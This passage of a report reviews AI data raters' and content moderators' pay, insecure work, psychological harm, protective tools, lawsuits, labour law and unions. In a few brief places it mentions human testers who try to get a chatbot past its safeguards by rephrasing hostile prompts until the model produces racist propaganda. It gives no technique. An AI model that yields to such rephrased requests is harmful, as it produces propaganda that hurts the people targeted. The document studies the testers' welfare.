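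The jobs were also insecure. GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and laid off hundreds in the following months. Sawyer said some found out on a Monday morning when their logins no longer worked. Goreja (2025), citing WIRED, reported that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs in August, most of them at GlobalLogic. AFP counted almost 250 dismissals there in September, and the two figures may overlap. Several of the workers had complained about pay and conditions, and many believed this was why they lost their jobs. GlobalLogic declined to comment to AFP and to Fraizer. Google said the employer was responsible for employment conditions, and told AFP that it audits its suppliers and expects them to treat workers fairly.

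### The market for experts

As AI models improve, developers need people who can judge answers in chemistry, mathematics or less common languages. Outlier, another Scale AI subsidiary, has advertised $30 to $50 an hour for biology experts, Malay speakers and people who can code in Spanish, according to AFP.

Some specialists earn far more than general labellers. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026), based on interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia, reports that people in richer countries with a doctorate or equivalent qualification can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, depending on the task. Yang notes that these tasks are rare and hard to get. Most of the interviewees did general work, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, for as little as A$6 a day. Ten interviews are too few to establish typical rates for either kind of work.

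A degree does not guarantee expert pay. GlobalLogic's super raters averaged only about $4 an hour more than its generalists. One worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had sought biology experts but gave nearly all of them the same tasks as everyone else. Neither Yang nor AFP says the best-paid experts label data for safety filters, so these rates are weak evidence of what such labelling pays.

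Anthropic told AFP that it requires its suppliers to pay labellers at least $16 an hour, a dollar more than the median in the American survey. OpenAI said that its rules for suppliers cover fair pay and workplace safety, but AFP's report gives no minimum rate.

| Evidence | Workers | Type of work | Pay | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo | About three dozen in Kenya | Safety labelling | $1.32–$2 an hour after tax; Sama says $1.46–$3.74 | $1.52 minimum for a Nairobi receptionist |
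| Pidoux and colleagues | 81, nearly all in Kenya | Mainly content moderation | 47 of 56 earned $500 a month or less | $590 average earnings in Kenya |
| Fairwork | 776 in 100 countries | Online work in general | Scores only | 4 of 16 platforms earned the minimum-wage point |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 in the United States | Data work in general | Median $15 an hour | $13.75 minimum in Missouri |
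| Alphabet Workers Union | GlobalLogic raters, number not given | Rating Google's AI, including some safety labelling | Averages of $17.47 and $21.85 an hour | $13.75 minimum in Missouri |
| Yang | 10 in China and Australia | Data work in general | From A$6 a day to A$800 an hour | None given |

### Unpaid time and sudden loss of work

Hourly rates usually leave out the time raters spend getting work. In the American survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for that time. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits another eight without pay earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour, which is below Missouri's minimum wage. More than half of respondents also took unpaid tests to qualify for jobs.

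Time limits can leave raters unpaid for some of their work. A Telus worker who checked YouTube videos for rule violations might get five minutes to review a three-hour video. Anyone who took ten minutes was still paid for five. According to a former Outlier worker, raters testing a model's safeguards had two hours to get past them and earned nothing if they failed.

Some workers do not know whether they will be paid. Yang found that Chinese platforms often pay only after the work is approved, whereas American platforms generally pay on submission. Mushro, who is affiliated with the labelling firm Sapien AI, surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America, and half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. She recruited them through online groups and referrals, and the sample is too small to show how common the problem is. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan labeller in Colombia, told AFP that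 one employer owed her around $900 for three months' work after a change to its payroll software.

Employees of outsourcing firms have a more predictable income, but often only for a few months at a time. Of the 63 African workers who gave the length of their contract, 15 had contracts shorter than three months, and 14 of those 15 had worked for Sama. Seven had no contract. Frequent contract renewal was also most common at Sama. Of 62 workers, 38 reported working more than eight hours a day.

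Raters can also lose work because of a decision by a company several steps removed from them. In 2023, American raters working on Google projects for Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later, Google ended its contract with Appen, citing efficiency. Silva could not establish how many raters this affected. In 2025, Google cut ties with Scale AI after Meta announced it would buy 49% of the company. A month later, Scale AI announced cuts affecting 500 subcontractors and 200 employees, though it told Silva that no evidence linked Meta's investment to raters' earnings or opportunities.

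Platforms can cut off individual workers too. Nearly a third of respondents to the American survey had been suspended, usually without pay. In March 2024, Remotasks abruptly closed many accounts in Kenya, and labellers say it still owes them money. Its parent company told AFP that it had closed the accounts because of rule violations and had paid for all completed tasks.

Secrecy agreements make such disputes hard to investigate. Fuentes had signed one, so she could not name the company that she says owes her money. Another worker, at a GlobalLogic subcontractor, could not describe the job in detail on a résumé. Of the 63 African respondents who listed problems at work, 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements and 52 mentioned fear of reprisal. Researchers can therefore more easily reach people who have already left or who belong to a union, and those people's experiences may be worse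 than average.

### What raters value about the work

Many raters want to keep these jobs and improve them. Respondents to the American survey valued working from home and setting their own hours, and 34% reported a disability. One GlobalLogic contractor caught COVID three times while working on a campus, with worse long-term symptoms each time, and returned to online work to avoid another infection. A Telus worker in Pennsylvania could rate content while her daughter played or napped. Others spoke of friendships with colleagues and pride in making AI more accurate.

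Flexibility is worth less when tasks are scarce. Mushro describes a mother in Caracas who logs in to Remotasks at four in the morning because all the tasks may be gone 15 minutes later. She keeps checking for work throughout the day while looking after her child and her own mother.

The African union's members likewise do not object to data work itself, but they want better conditions and recognition of the skill it takes. When AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked American workers which benefits they would like, 63% chose paid time for their wellbeing, 51% better health insurance and 35% the ability to refuse sensitive content. Most said they could already opt out or move to another project, but this can cost them income. One Telus worker, who had watched videos of people dying and cats being tortured, said that without sensitive content there might be no tasks left.

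## What does reading harmful material do to raters?

Viewing disturbing material at work can cause lasting psychological injury, but nobody has measured how many AI raters suffer it. Apart from a few accounts from raters, such as the Sama workers, the evidence comes mostly from content moderators. Most trials of protective tools used crowd workers or volunteers who acted as moderators for an hour or less.

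### The injuries, and how researchers measure them

The most serious condition in this research is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with PTSD have unwanted memories that keep returning, and they may be constantly alert to danger, frightened or angry. As McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues explain in *No Evidence of Protection* (2026), the standard American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, allows the diagnosis for someone who saw the traumatic event only on a screen if watching it was part of their job. This covers a moderator who watches a recorded murder, but it is less clear that it covers a rater who has the same symptoms after reading a rape scene invented by a chatbot.

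Secondary trauma is a broader term for similar symptoms in people exposed to the suffering of others, such as social workers and police officers. Some also come to see the world differently, for example by deciding that most people cannot be trusted. Moderators also report more common problems, including anxiety, depression and poor sleep. In *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023), moderators described anger, intrusive thoughts and emotional numbing, in which the material gradually stopped affecting them. Numbing complicates the research because a numbed moderator might report little distress on a questionnaire.

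Most studies rely on screening questionnaires. In a common one, the CORE-10, people rate how often in the past week they have had each of ten problems, such as anxiety or trouble coping. Each answer scores 0 to 4, for a maximum of 40. A total of 10 or less counts as non-clinical, 13 or more is associated with depression, and 25 or more indicates severe distress. Hundreds of people can fill in such a form anonymously, but their scores don't show whether the distress comes from a month of violent videos or from something else, such as debt or a bereavement.

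To make a diagnosis, a clinician has to ask what the person was exposed to, how long the symptoms have lasted and whether something else explains them. Psychiatrists at a Barcelona hospital described a moderator with PTSD in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024). A single case shows that the injury occurs, but not how often. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few studies, all very recent, that tried to measure or improve reviewers' wellbeing, and little agreement on what to measure.

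### What surveys of moderators found

The best figures come from two surveys by overlapping teams at Middlesex University. The first, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. Of the 188 who completed the CORE-10 distress questionnaire, 34.6% had moderate to severe distress and 47.6% scored 13 or more. Only 6.9% were in the healthy range. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) misreports this result as 93.1% with moderate to severe distress. That figure includes everyone outside the healthy range, many of whom had scores too low to suggest a clinical problem.

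Moderators who were struggling may have been more willing to answer an open survey. For the second survey, reported in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) therefore approached all the moderators at one international entertainment company. Of about 200 moderators, 160 replied. This time 24.4% had moderate to severe distress and 34% scored 13 or more.

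Part of the drop may come from the better sample, but the two groups differed in other ways. The company's moderators were younger, mostly men and mostly in Asia, and had averaged 21 months in the job, compared with 52 in the first survey. Neither survey was designed to follow people who had quit, who may have been the worst affected.

Even the lower figures look high compared with those for other groups. Spence and DeMarco cite one study in which 17.2% of students had moderate to severe distress, and another in which the general population averaged 4.7 on the CORE-10. The moderators they studied averaged 10.7. But these comparisons come from separate studies of different people. To isolate the effect of the material, researchers would need to compare moderators with people who do equally repetitive, closely monitored work for similar pay but see nothing disturbing.

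The closest thing to such a comparison suggests the opposite. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 89 of the moderators had previously worked in customer support, and half of them said their wellbeing had improved since the move. The researchers suggest that a wellbeing service designed for moderators may be the reason. People who felt worse after the move may also have already left.

Distress was higher among people who saw more of the harmful material, which is the strongest sign that the material itself matters. In the second survey, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma. The pattern was similar in the first survey.

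One weakness of this evidence is that moderators themselves reported how often they saw something distressing. A person who is already anxious may find more of the same material distressing, so they report more exposure. Participants also answered each survey only once, so neither survey can show whether the distress began before or after the exposure.

### Text, images and role-play

Raters who train text filters mostly read, but moderators may see text, photographs and videos in the same week. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 77% of moderators had encountered hate speech and 34% had encountered child sexual abuse material. The surveys do not separate the effects of text from those of images.

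Text alone can upset people, even when it is fairly mild. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) cites a report that people labelling ordinary news articles had nightmares and felt overwhelmed by the bad news. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 volunteers moderated 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. The researchers scored mood from −24 to +24 by subtracting ratings of negative feelings from ratings of positive ones. Among the 20 people who read the comments unaltered, the average fell from 12 to 2 during the task, which took about 18 minutes. No group moderated only harmless comments, so some of this drop may have been boredom or tiredness. The volunteers had also watched a meditation video just before the first measurement, which may have raised their starting scores.

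Images have a clear short-term effect too. McDonough and colleagues showed 202 crowd workers 32 images, most of them disturbing, and asked whether each broke Facebook's rules. Average anxiety rose from 9.3 to 14.3 on a scale from 6 to 24. The participants then read an unrelated article for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind, which happened about ten times on average. The two experiments used different scales, so their results cannot show whether images are worse than text.

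Pendse and colleagues describe a laboratory study that comes closer to a direct comparison. In this virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text, but stronger signs when they could see and hear her. This suggests that an image is more upsetting than a passage of text. But a text rater's job is not necessarily safer, since raters may read many long passages in a shift, as those at Sama did.

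People who write hostile test prompts face a further risk because they help create the harmful material. Someone checking whether a chatbot will produce racist propaganda may have to write as a white supremacist would, and keep rephrasing the request until the model complies. Pendse and colleagues argue that this can cause moral injury, which is guilt or shame at having acted against one's own beliefs. They cite a study in which testers reported intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and constant alertness. They also cite research in which American veterans who had killed had more symptoms of PTSD than those who had seen similar violence but had not killed.

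The comparison with veterans is weak because a tester knows that nobody is being hurt. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that testers who worked for Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. Their paper argues convincingly that role-play can be harmful, but it gives no figures on how many testers are harmed.

### Quotas, isolation and insecure work

The first Middlesex survey also covered working conditions. Moderators were less distressed if they could talk to colleagues about upsetting content and if they received feedback on how their work helped users. They were more distressed if they felt bad about taking breaks. Once the researchers controlled for these three factors, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant.

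The researchers conclude that a supportive workplace can protect moderators. The same result could also arise if distress makes people withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about resting. The result does not show that the material is harmless, because the workplaces with the most disturbing queues may also offer the least support.

GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development ministry, describes how working conditions could make the harm worse. It draws on existing research and consultations with workers, labour organisers and other experts in Africa and Asia. Some workers have only seconds to judge each item and must reach 98% or 99% accuracy. Bonuses can make up 50% to 70% of their pay, so missing a target is expensive. In the Philippines, whole teams can lose days off when one member falls behind. This gives colleagues a reason to pressure one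 another, although the survey suggests that support from colleagues is among the things that help most.

According to GIZ, secrecy agreements add to workers' isolation by discouraging them from describing what they have seen to their families, or even to a therapist. Some workers avoid the company's counsellors because they fear losing their jobs. Participants in Indonesia said that wellness breaks counted against workers' productivity or had to be made up in unpaid overtime. Because GIZ did not survey a representative sample, its report cannot show how common these practices are. Remote raters on crowdwork platforms may be even more isolated, since many have no colleagues to talk to.

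### Blurring images and softening text

Blurring reduces what a rater sees, but it can hide the detail needed for a correct label. Das and colleagues tested this trade-off with crowd workers, who each sorted nine images as sexual, graphic or safe. Some saw the original images, and others saw them with a fixed medium or strong blur. The rest saw a strong blur that they could reduce with a slider, clear in small patches by clicking, or clear temporarily by moving the mouse over part of the image.

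Fixed blurring reduced accuracy by 11.5 percentage points at the medium level and 26.9 points at the strong level, compared with the originals. Accuracy did not fall significantly with the three adjustable versions, and the task took about as long as with the originals.

The mouse-over version gave the best emotional results. Only 18% of the people who used it agreed that such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw the originals. Clicking seemed to make matters worse, with 51% agreeing. But people had worked for only about 14 minutes when they were asked to imagine doing the job. On more direct measures of comfort and of positive and negative experience, the designs did not differ significantly.

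Other tests of altered images have had conflicting results. Das and colleagues describe an earlier trial with professional moderators at Google, in which showing images in greyscale improved the moderators' positive feelings, and they still caught the most extreme content. Blurring irritated them, even though they could remove it by moving the mouse over the image. McDonough and colleagues cite a newer simulation by several of the same researchers, in which neither greyscale nor blurring reduced the harm.

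One possible reason is that people imagine what they cannot see, or dread seeing it. In *A nervous wait*, Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister (2023) found that Instagram's blurred warning screens made people anxious beforehand without reducing their reaction to the image underneath. But these were ordinary viewers, and moderators who expect disturbing images all day may react differently.

For text, Park and colleagues built HateBuffer, which can cover the name of the group a comment attacks, replace offensive phrases with milder ones, or do both and let the moderator click to see the original. They compared these three versions with unaltered comments, using 20 people for each.

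| What participants saw | Mood before and after | Average hate rating, 1 to 5 | Accuracy | Time for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered comments | 12.0 to 2.0 | 3.94 | 79% | 18 minutes |
| Target hidden | 10.7 to 2.7 | 3.56 | 75% | 18 minutes |
| Offensive phrases softened | 10.4 to 0.2 | 3.66 | 80% | 26 minutes |
| Both, with originals on request | 10.4 to −0.3 | 3.58 | 79% | 25 minutes |

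Mood fell and fatigue rose in every group, and the tool did not significantly reduce either effect. Still, 75% of those who read softened phrases said the feature had helped their mental wellbeing. Some said it kept them from absorbing the opinions they were reading, a benefit that a mood questionnaire might not detect.

Neither accuracy nor the share of hateful comments that participants deleted differed significantly between the groups, but with only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest drop in either. It is more certain that the softened phrases slowed participants down. A rater paid by the comment would earn about 30% less an hour with them than with the originals.

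Softened text would cause a problem for training filters. People who used HateBuffer rated the hateful comments as less severe, as its designers intended. But some raters are paid to record severity, as OpenAI's were. If raters judged softened comments and the developer attached their labels to the originals, the filter would learn to treat hateful language as milder than it is. The tool is better suited to moderators who only have to keep or delete comments than to raters.

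Some guides for journalists recommend imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. McDonough and colleagues gave this instruction to about half of their 202 participants. It made no significant difference to anxiety, mood or the number of intrusive memories, although those memories were somewhat less vivid and less unwanted. Participants who said the technique had helped became more anxious during the task than those who said it had not. People who are more sensitive to such images may be more eager to believe that a technique works, so workers' own opinions of a remedy are weak evidence that it protects them.

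### Exposure limits, rotation and the right to skip

Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating moderators between types of content and making breaks compulsory. They cite evidence from high-exposure jobs but did not test either measure. Their survey offers some indirect support. Moderators who saw distressing content weekly or monthly had almost the same distress scores as those who saw it less often, and only the daily group scored noticeably higher. If the material caused that difference, companies could help most by making sure nobody sees it every day.

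A drawback of rotation is that it exposes more people to the same material. Suppose one rater reads 200 violent passages a day, five days a week. If five raters each took one of those days, the first rater would read 200 passages a week instead of 1,000, but four other people would also read 200 each. Whether this reduces the total harm depends on how steeply the risk rises with exposure, and two surveys of moderators are not enough to determine that.

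A limit on hours may also protect raters less than it appears to. Active learning concentrates harmful texts in the batches it selects, so two raters who work the same hours may read very different amounts of harmful material. A limit on the number of harmful items would be more precise. The developer could estimate that number in advance from the current filter's scores, though the estimate would leave out harmful texts the filter fails to detect.

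What people do during breaks may also matter, but the results are mixed. Park and colleagues describe a study in which pleasant videos reduced negative feelings among people labelling footage of car accidents. McDonough and colleagues discuss another in which cute or relaxing pictures increased stress among experienced moderators. The researchers in that study thought the pictures might have triggered compassion fatigue, which is exhaustion from caring about other people's suffering.

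The right to skip an item is the simplest protection. Das and colleagues argue that just knowing they have control can reduce the emotional burden on raters, but they tested control over blurring, not permission to skip. Skipping may alter the labels. One of Park's participants said that hateful comments about her own gender would hurt her more if she could see the target. If raters tend to skip attacks on their own group, the labels for those attacks will come mainly from people outside it. A developer could check for this by recording which items raters skip, as long as the records are not used against the raters.

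### Counselling and resilience training

In Spence and DeMarco's survey, about two-thirds of the moderators had used their company's wellbeing services. Users had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than non-users, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. An earlier survey by the same team found no significant link between using the services and any of these three measures. Counselling may help more than these results suggest, because people who feel worse may be more likely to seek it. Of all the respondents, 61% said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health.

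Trust in the service may affect how well it works. About 31% of the moderators had at least some concern about confidentiality, and those who did were more distressed than the others. Participants in GIZ's consultations complained that group sessions in Indonesia were generic and did not deal with trauma.

The longest follow-up comes from TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that trains its moderators during paid hours in practical resilience skills, such as ways to calm the nervous system. For *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) surveyed 311 moderators in their first three months at the firm and again after five to ten months. They surveyed 131 of them a third time, after 11 to 16 months. Average scores for secondary trauma did not change significantly. Burnout rose slightly, and resilience and satisfaction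 from helping others fell slightly.

The researchers, who all work for TaskUs, see the steady trauma scores as a sign that the programme may protect people. But the study had no comparison group, so the scores might have been just as steady without the programme. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological resilience before hiring them, so its moderators are a poor guide to other workforces.

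Another problem is that 180 people were missing from the third survey. Some had not been at the firm long enough, while others had left or did not reply, and the researchers could not tell which. The published averages imply that these people averaged about 22.3 for secondary trauma at the second survey, compared with 20.4 for those who stayed. The final results therefore describe a group that was already doing slightly better.

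Savio and colleagues argue that withholding the training from some moderators to create a comparison group would be unethical, and suggest comparing different programmes instead. Researchers could also introduce a new programme at different sites in a random order. Every moderator would eventually receive it, and the sites still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

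## Who is responsible for raters' conditions, and what has changed them?

An outsourced rater's conditions depend on both the AI developer and the outsourcing firm, but the rater has a contract only with the firm. The developer decides what the rater will read, when the labels are due and how much it will pay the firm. The firm decides the rater's wage, breaks and counselling, within the limits of that payment. When something goes wrong, each company can say the other is responsible, as OpenAI and Sama did over the Kenyan project.

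The developer usually has more bargaining power than the data-work company it hires. Silva found that a single client can account for between 14% and 48% of a data-work company's revenue, while large developers spread their work across many suppliers. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. Appen then had to cut costs by $13.5 million and lay off at least 100 direct employees. A company that wants lower quotas or longer breaks for its workers has to charge more or accept a lower profit, and either may be risky if one client provides a third of its revenue. But the company still makes some decisions itself, such as whether a distressed worker can see a counsellor alone.

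Developers already set some conditions for their suppliers. Amazon screens the labelling companies on its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and checks whether their staff sign secrecy agreements. Silva found no sign that Amazon also screens them for working conditions. Some developers also own stakes in data-work companies. At least nine such companies, besides Scale AI, have received investment from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia.

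### The Kenyan lawsuits

The longest legal fight over this division of responsibility is in Kenya, and most of the people suing are content moderators. Daniel Motaung reviewed Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. Sama fired him in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organise, according to MediaWell's summary of TIME's reporting. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting.

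A second case began in March 2023, when Sama was about to lay off its Facebook moderators and Meta was moving the work to another outsourcing firm, Majorel. The moderators said Majorel had instructions not to hire them. *The Facebook-Sama layoffs* (2023), by Foxglove, a campaign group supporting the moderators, quotes a recruiter who said of candidates from Sama, "it's a strict no". According to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, the case started with 43 moderators and grew to about 185, who want $1.6 billion in compensation.

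Much of the argument so far has been about whether Kenyan courts can hear the claims against Meta. Meta said they could not, because it is not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The labour court rejected this in April 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed with the labour court in September 2024. Meta then asked the labour court to pause the second case, arguing that the Supreme Court should settle the constitutional issues first. The judge refused in July 2025, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Court allows Facebook moderators' case against Meta to proceed*.

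These rulings allow the moderators to sue Meta in Kenya but do not establish that Meta is responsible for what happened to them. The judge was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the decisions without setting a new date (allAfrica, 2026). In November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) still described the legal fight as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed.

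The moderators have won some temporary protection. In March 2023 the court blocked the layoffs and the move to Majorel until it could hold a hearing. After some moderators staged a sit-in over their April salaries, the court ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators while the case continued, according to Business Today's *Kenya-based Data Firm Ordered to Pay Fired Facebook Moderators*. Settlement talks with Meta collapsed that October. Kiana Monique Arendse, one of the moderators, told allAfrica that the long case had made it harder for her to find work and support her family.

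A newer lawsuit involves work closer to that of raters. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reported in August that 30 former moderators were suing over work that included training Meta's AI on footage from its Ray-Ban smart glasses. They say they had to watch violence, nudity and the sexual exploitation of children. Secrecy agreements usually keep such material out of public view, but the moderators attached links to about a dozen examples for the judge to see. They want 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. The court has not yet tested their allegations.

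Sama may not be able to pay damages if it loses. Time (2026) reported in November that the company was going into liquidation, so workers who win may have to share what is left with its other creditors. They may therefore receive little unless the court also holds Meta liable.

### Lawsuits in the United States

An American case has done more to change working conditions. Facebook settled with moderators in the United States in 2020, three years before the mass lawsuit in Kenya, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'* notes. Facebook agreed to pay $52 million, give moderators better access to counselling, and change their tools, for example by muting videos and showing them in greyscale by default. The settlement did not require proof that these measures work, and later tests of greyscale images have had mixed results.

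In lawsuits filed in California in December 2024 and January 2025, some raters said Scale AI had wrongly classified them as independent contractors, which deprived them of protections such as overtime pay. In another, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, raters said that working on prompts about violence, suicide and abuse had harmed them psychologically. Scale AI said it warned people about sensitive material and let them opt out. These suits are all against the company that recruited and paid the raters, so even a complete victory would not establish that the developers who bought the labels were responsible. A settlement would pay the raters without deciding whether Scale AI had broken the law.

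Some raters may be unable to sue as a group. Silva cites an Intercept Brasil report that one crowdwork platform used by Google required workers to give up their right to collective legal action. Few people would hire a lawyer on their own to recover a few hundred dollars.

### What privacy law can reveal

Workers have a cheaper option under European privacy law, which lets anyone it covers ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Scale AI's Outlier platform, covering workers in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, Hetzscholdt (2026) published ChatGPT's analysis of the complaints. According to this analysis, the workers say that Outlier let outside companies track them, made them submit to facial checks and left their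 requests for data unanswered for months. Scale AI did not immediately comment, and regulators had not yet ruled on the complaints.

The unanswered requests should be the easiest part to prove, because the workers have dated messages. Some workers made the requests partly to find out whether automated systems were making decisions about them. A suspended rater needs that information to challenge the suspension. The facial checks are harder to judge. Outlier states in its privacy policy that it may measure a person's face at sign-up and again later, so the dispute is over whether this is lawful.

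Privacy law can sometimes also help workers outside Europe. Kauna Malgwi, a former Facebook moderator in Nigeria, could use it against Sama because the company has an office in the Netherlands. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Sama sent her some payslips and part of her secrecy agreement, but she says it did not disclose that it had shared her data with Meta. She learned this by asking Facebook. Facebook's reply documents a connection that outsourced workers often struggle to prove, though it does not make Meta her employer.

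### New labour rules

The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses whether a platform worker is an employee, the central question in several of the Scale AI lawsuits. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the directive treats that person as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

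The directive came into force in 2024, but EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so what a rater can claim depends on the country. It covers work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. An Outlier worker in Italy could benefit, but a labeller in Kenya doing the same tasks for the same client could not. The directive would also do little for raters already employed by an outsourcing firm. They know who their employer is, but that employer may have little control over the price or the deadline.

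The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, has been developing a binding standard for platform work that could cover raters in any country. But an ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and it normally takes effect a year after the second ratification. A convention put to the agency's conference in June 2026 therefore could not take effect before mid-2027.

Another European law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, could do more for raters abroad. From July 2029, it will require very large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers, including those outside the EU, and to act on what they find. Silva expects it to cover the big technology companies, though she notes that legislators have weakened it.

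### Voluntary standards

Developers can also raise standards without waiting for a law. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, has published guidelines for buying data work. It recommends that developers pay at least a local living wage, choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions and provide a way to raise problems. It also recommends a small pilot before each project. The pilot shows how long a task takes, so a developer that pays by the task can set a rate that gives workers the intended hourly wage.

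Google has adopted guidelines for buying data work ethically. Amazon says its standards require suppliers to provide safe conditions and treat workers with dignity. Microsoft has studied the human rights risks in its AI supply chain and identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions. Silva could not tell whether any of this has made much difference, because the companies disclose so little. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which labelling services they used.

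From the little evidence available, the living-wage recommendation does not appear to have had much effect. None of the four Big Tech suppliers that Fairwork has assessed pays a living wage. Anthropic's minimum of $16 an hour for its suppliers' labellers is more specific than most promises, and a rater who knew that Anthropic was the client could check it against a payslip. But a rater who knows a project only by its code name cannot tell who the client is.

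Outside inspection looks more promising, since Humans in the Loop made changes while Fairwork was assessing it. But Humans in the Loop is a small firm and it cooperated, so a large company that did not want to be inspected might respond differently.

### Unions and strikes

The clearest pay rise in this field came after workers organised. American raters on Appen's Google projects won a 45% raise in 2023 with support from the Alphabet Workers Union. Google later ended the contract.

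In Kenya, more than 150 moderators who worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT formed the African Content Moderators Union in May 2023, with help from the Communication Workers Union of Kenya, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Because the union spans companies, members can stay in it when a client moves its work from one outsourcing firm to another.

Kenya's Data Labelers Association represents people whose work is closer to that of AI raters. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornographic videos frame by frame, then work a second job posing as a sex chatbot. He says in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) that he developed insomnia and PTSD and that the work damaged his marriage. The association wants higher pay, better mental health care and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. In February 2026, it signed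 up new members at one of its largest events, in Nairobi.

In January 2026, employees of the outsourcing firm Covalen in Dublin, who do AI training and other work for Meta, went on strike over union recognition, pay, leave and redundancy terms. Redundancy pay matters to people whose jobs depend on a client's contract because it protects them if the client leaves. An outsourcing firm can also agree to it without the client's consent, though it still has to find the money.

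Organising can put workers' jobs at risk. Motaung lost his job, and several GlobalLogic raters dismissed in 2025 believed their complaints were the reason. Of the four suppliers Fairwork has assessed, only one protects workers' freedom to organise.

### Could better conditions cost raters their jobs?

If raters become more expensive or more likely to sue, a developer can move the work to another country or automate it. Events in Nairobi give this argument some support. Meta moved its moderation work away from Sama in 2023, after Motaung sued. In April 2026, Meta ended another large contract, and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs. Most of these workers trained AI systems, according to HapaKenya (2026). Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep the contract.

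Similarly, a Telus subsidiary in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of its moderation contract with Meta. More than half of them had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The main unions agreed to the redundancy package, but a smaller union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, arguing that they were retaliation.

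In both cities the layoffs followed legal action, but that does not prove the legal action caused them. Sama kept labelling data for Meta for three years after it stopped moderating for the company, while both fought the moderators in court, according to an Associated Press report carried by WHIO. If lawsuits alone drove clients away, Meta had good reason to leave much sooner. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub* describes other pressures, including better automation and clients' cost-cutting. Developers also move work for reasons unrelated to raters. Google left Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it, reportedly to keep Google's plans and data from a competitor.

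Lawsuits may threaten these jobs more than higher wages do. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for work that earned most labellers less than $1.50 an hour after tax. If Sama had raised wages by a dollar an hour and passed on the full cost, its price would have risen by 8%, or somewhat more with tax. A developer could probably absorb that increase, but would find it much harder to budget for a $1.6 billion lawsuit.

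The fear of losing jobs also affects governments. Kenya's president, William Ruto, has promised a million jobs in outsourcing and other computer-based services, according to Fairwork's (2025) report on Sama. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government has in effect taken Meta's side to attract such work. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group, instead takes the layoffs as evidence that relying on outsourcing for an AI industry is like "building a house on sand", because a foreign client can end the jobs at any time, whether or not the workers have complained.

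A rule that applies in only one country is the easiest to avoid, because the developer can buy the same labels elsewhere. The EU's due diligence law is meant to bind developers wherever their raters live, and rules like that would remove much of the reason to move the work. Developers could still replace raters with models that write the labels.

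## Does it matter who the raters are?

A filter learns to predict its raters' labels, so different raters could produce a different filter. Raters' race, gender and nationality affect their labels, but usually explain only a small part of the disagreement between raters. Beliefs and individual differences tend to explain more. On some texts, though, groups disagree sharply, especially when the text is about one of them.

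### Dialect, race and belief

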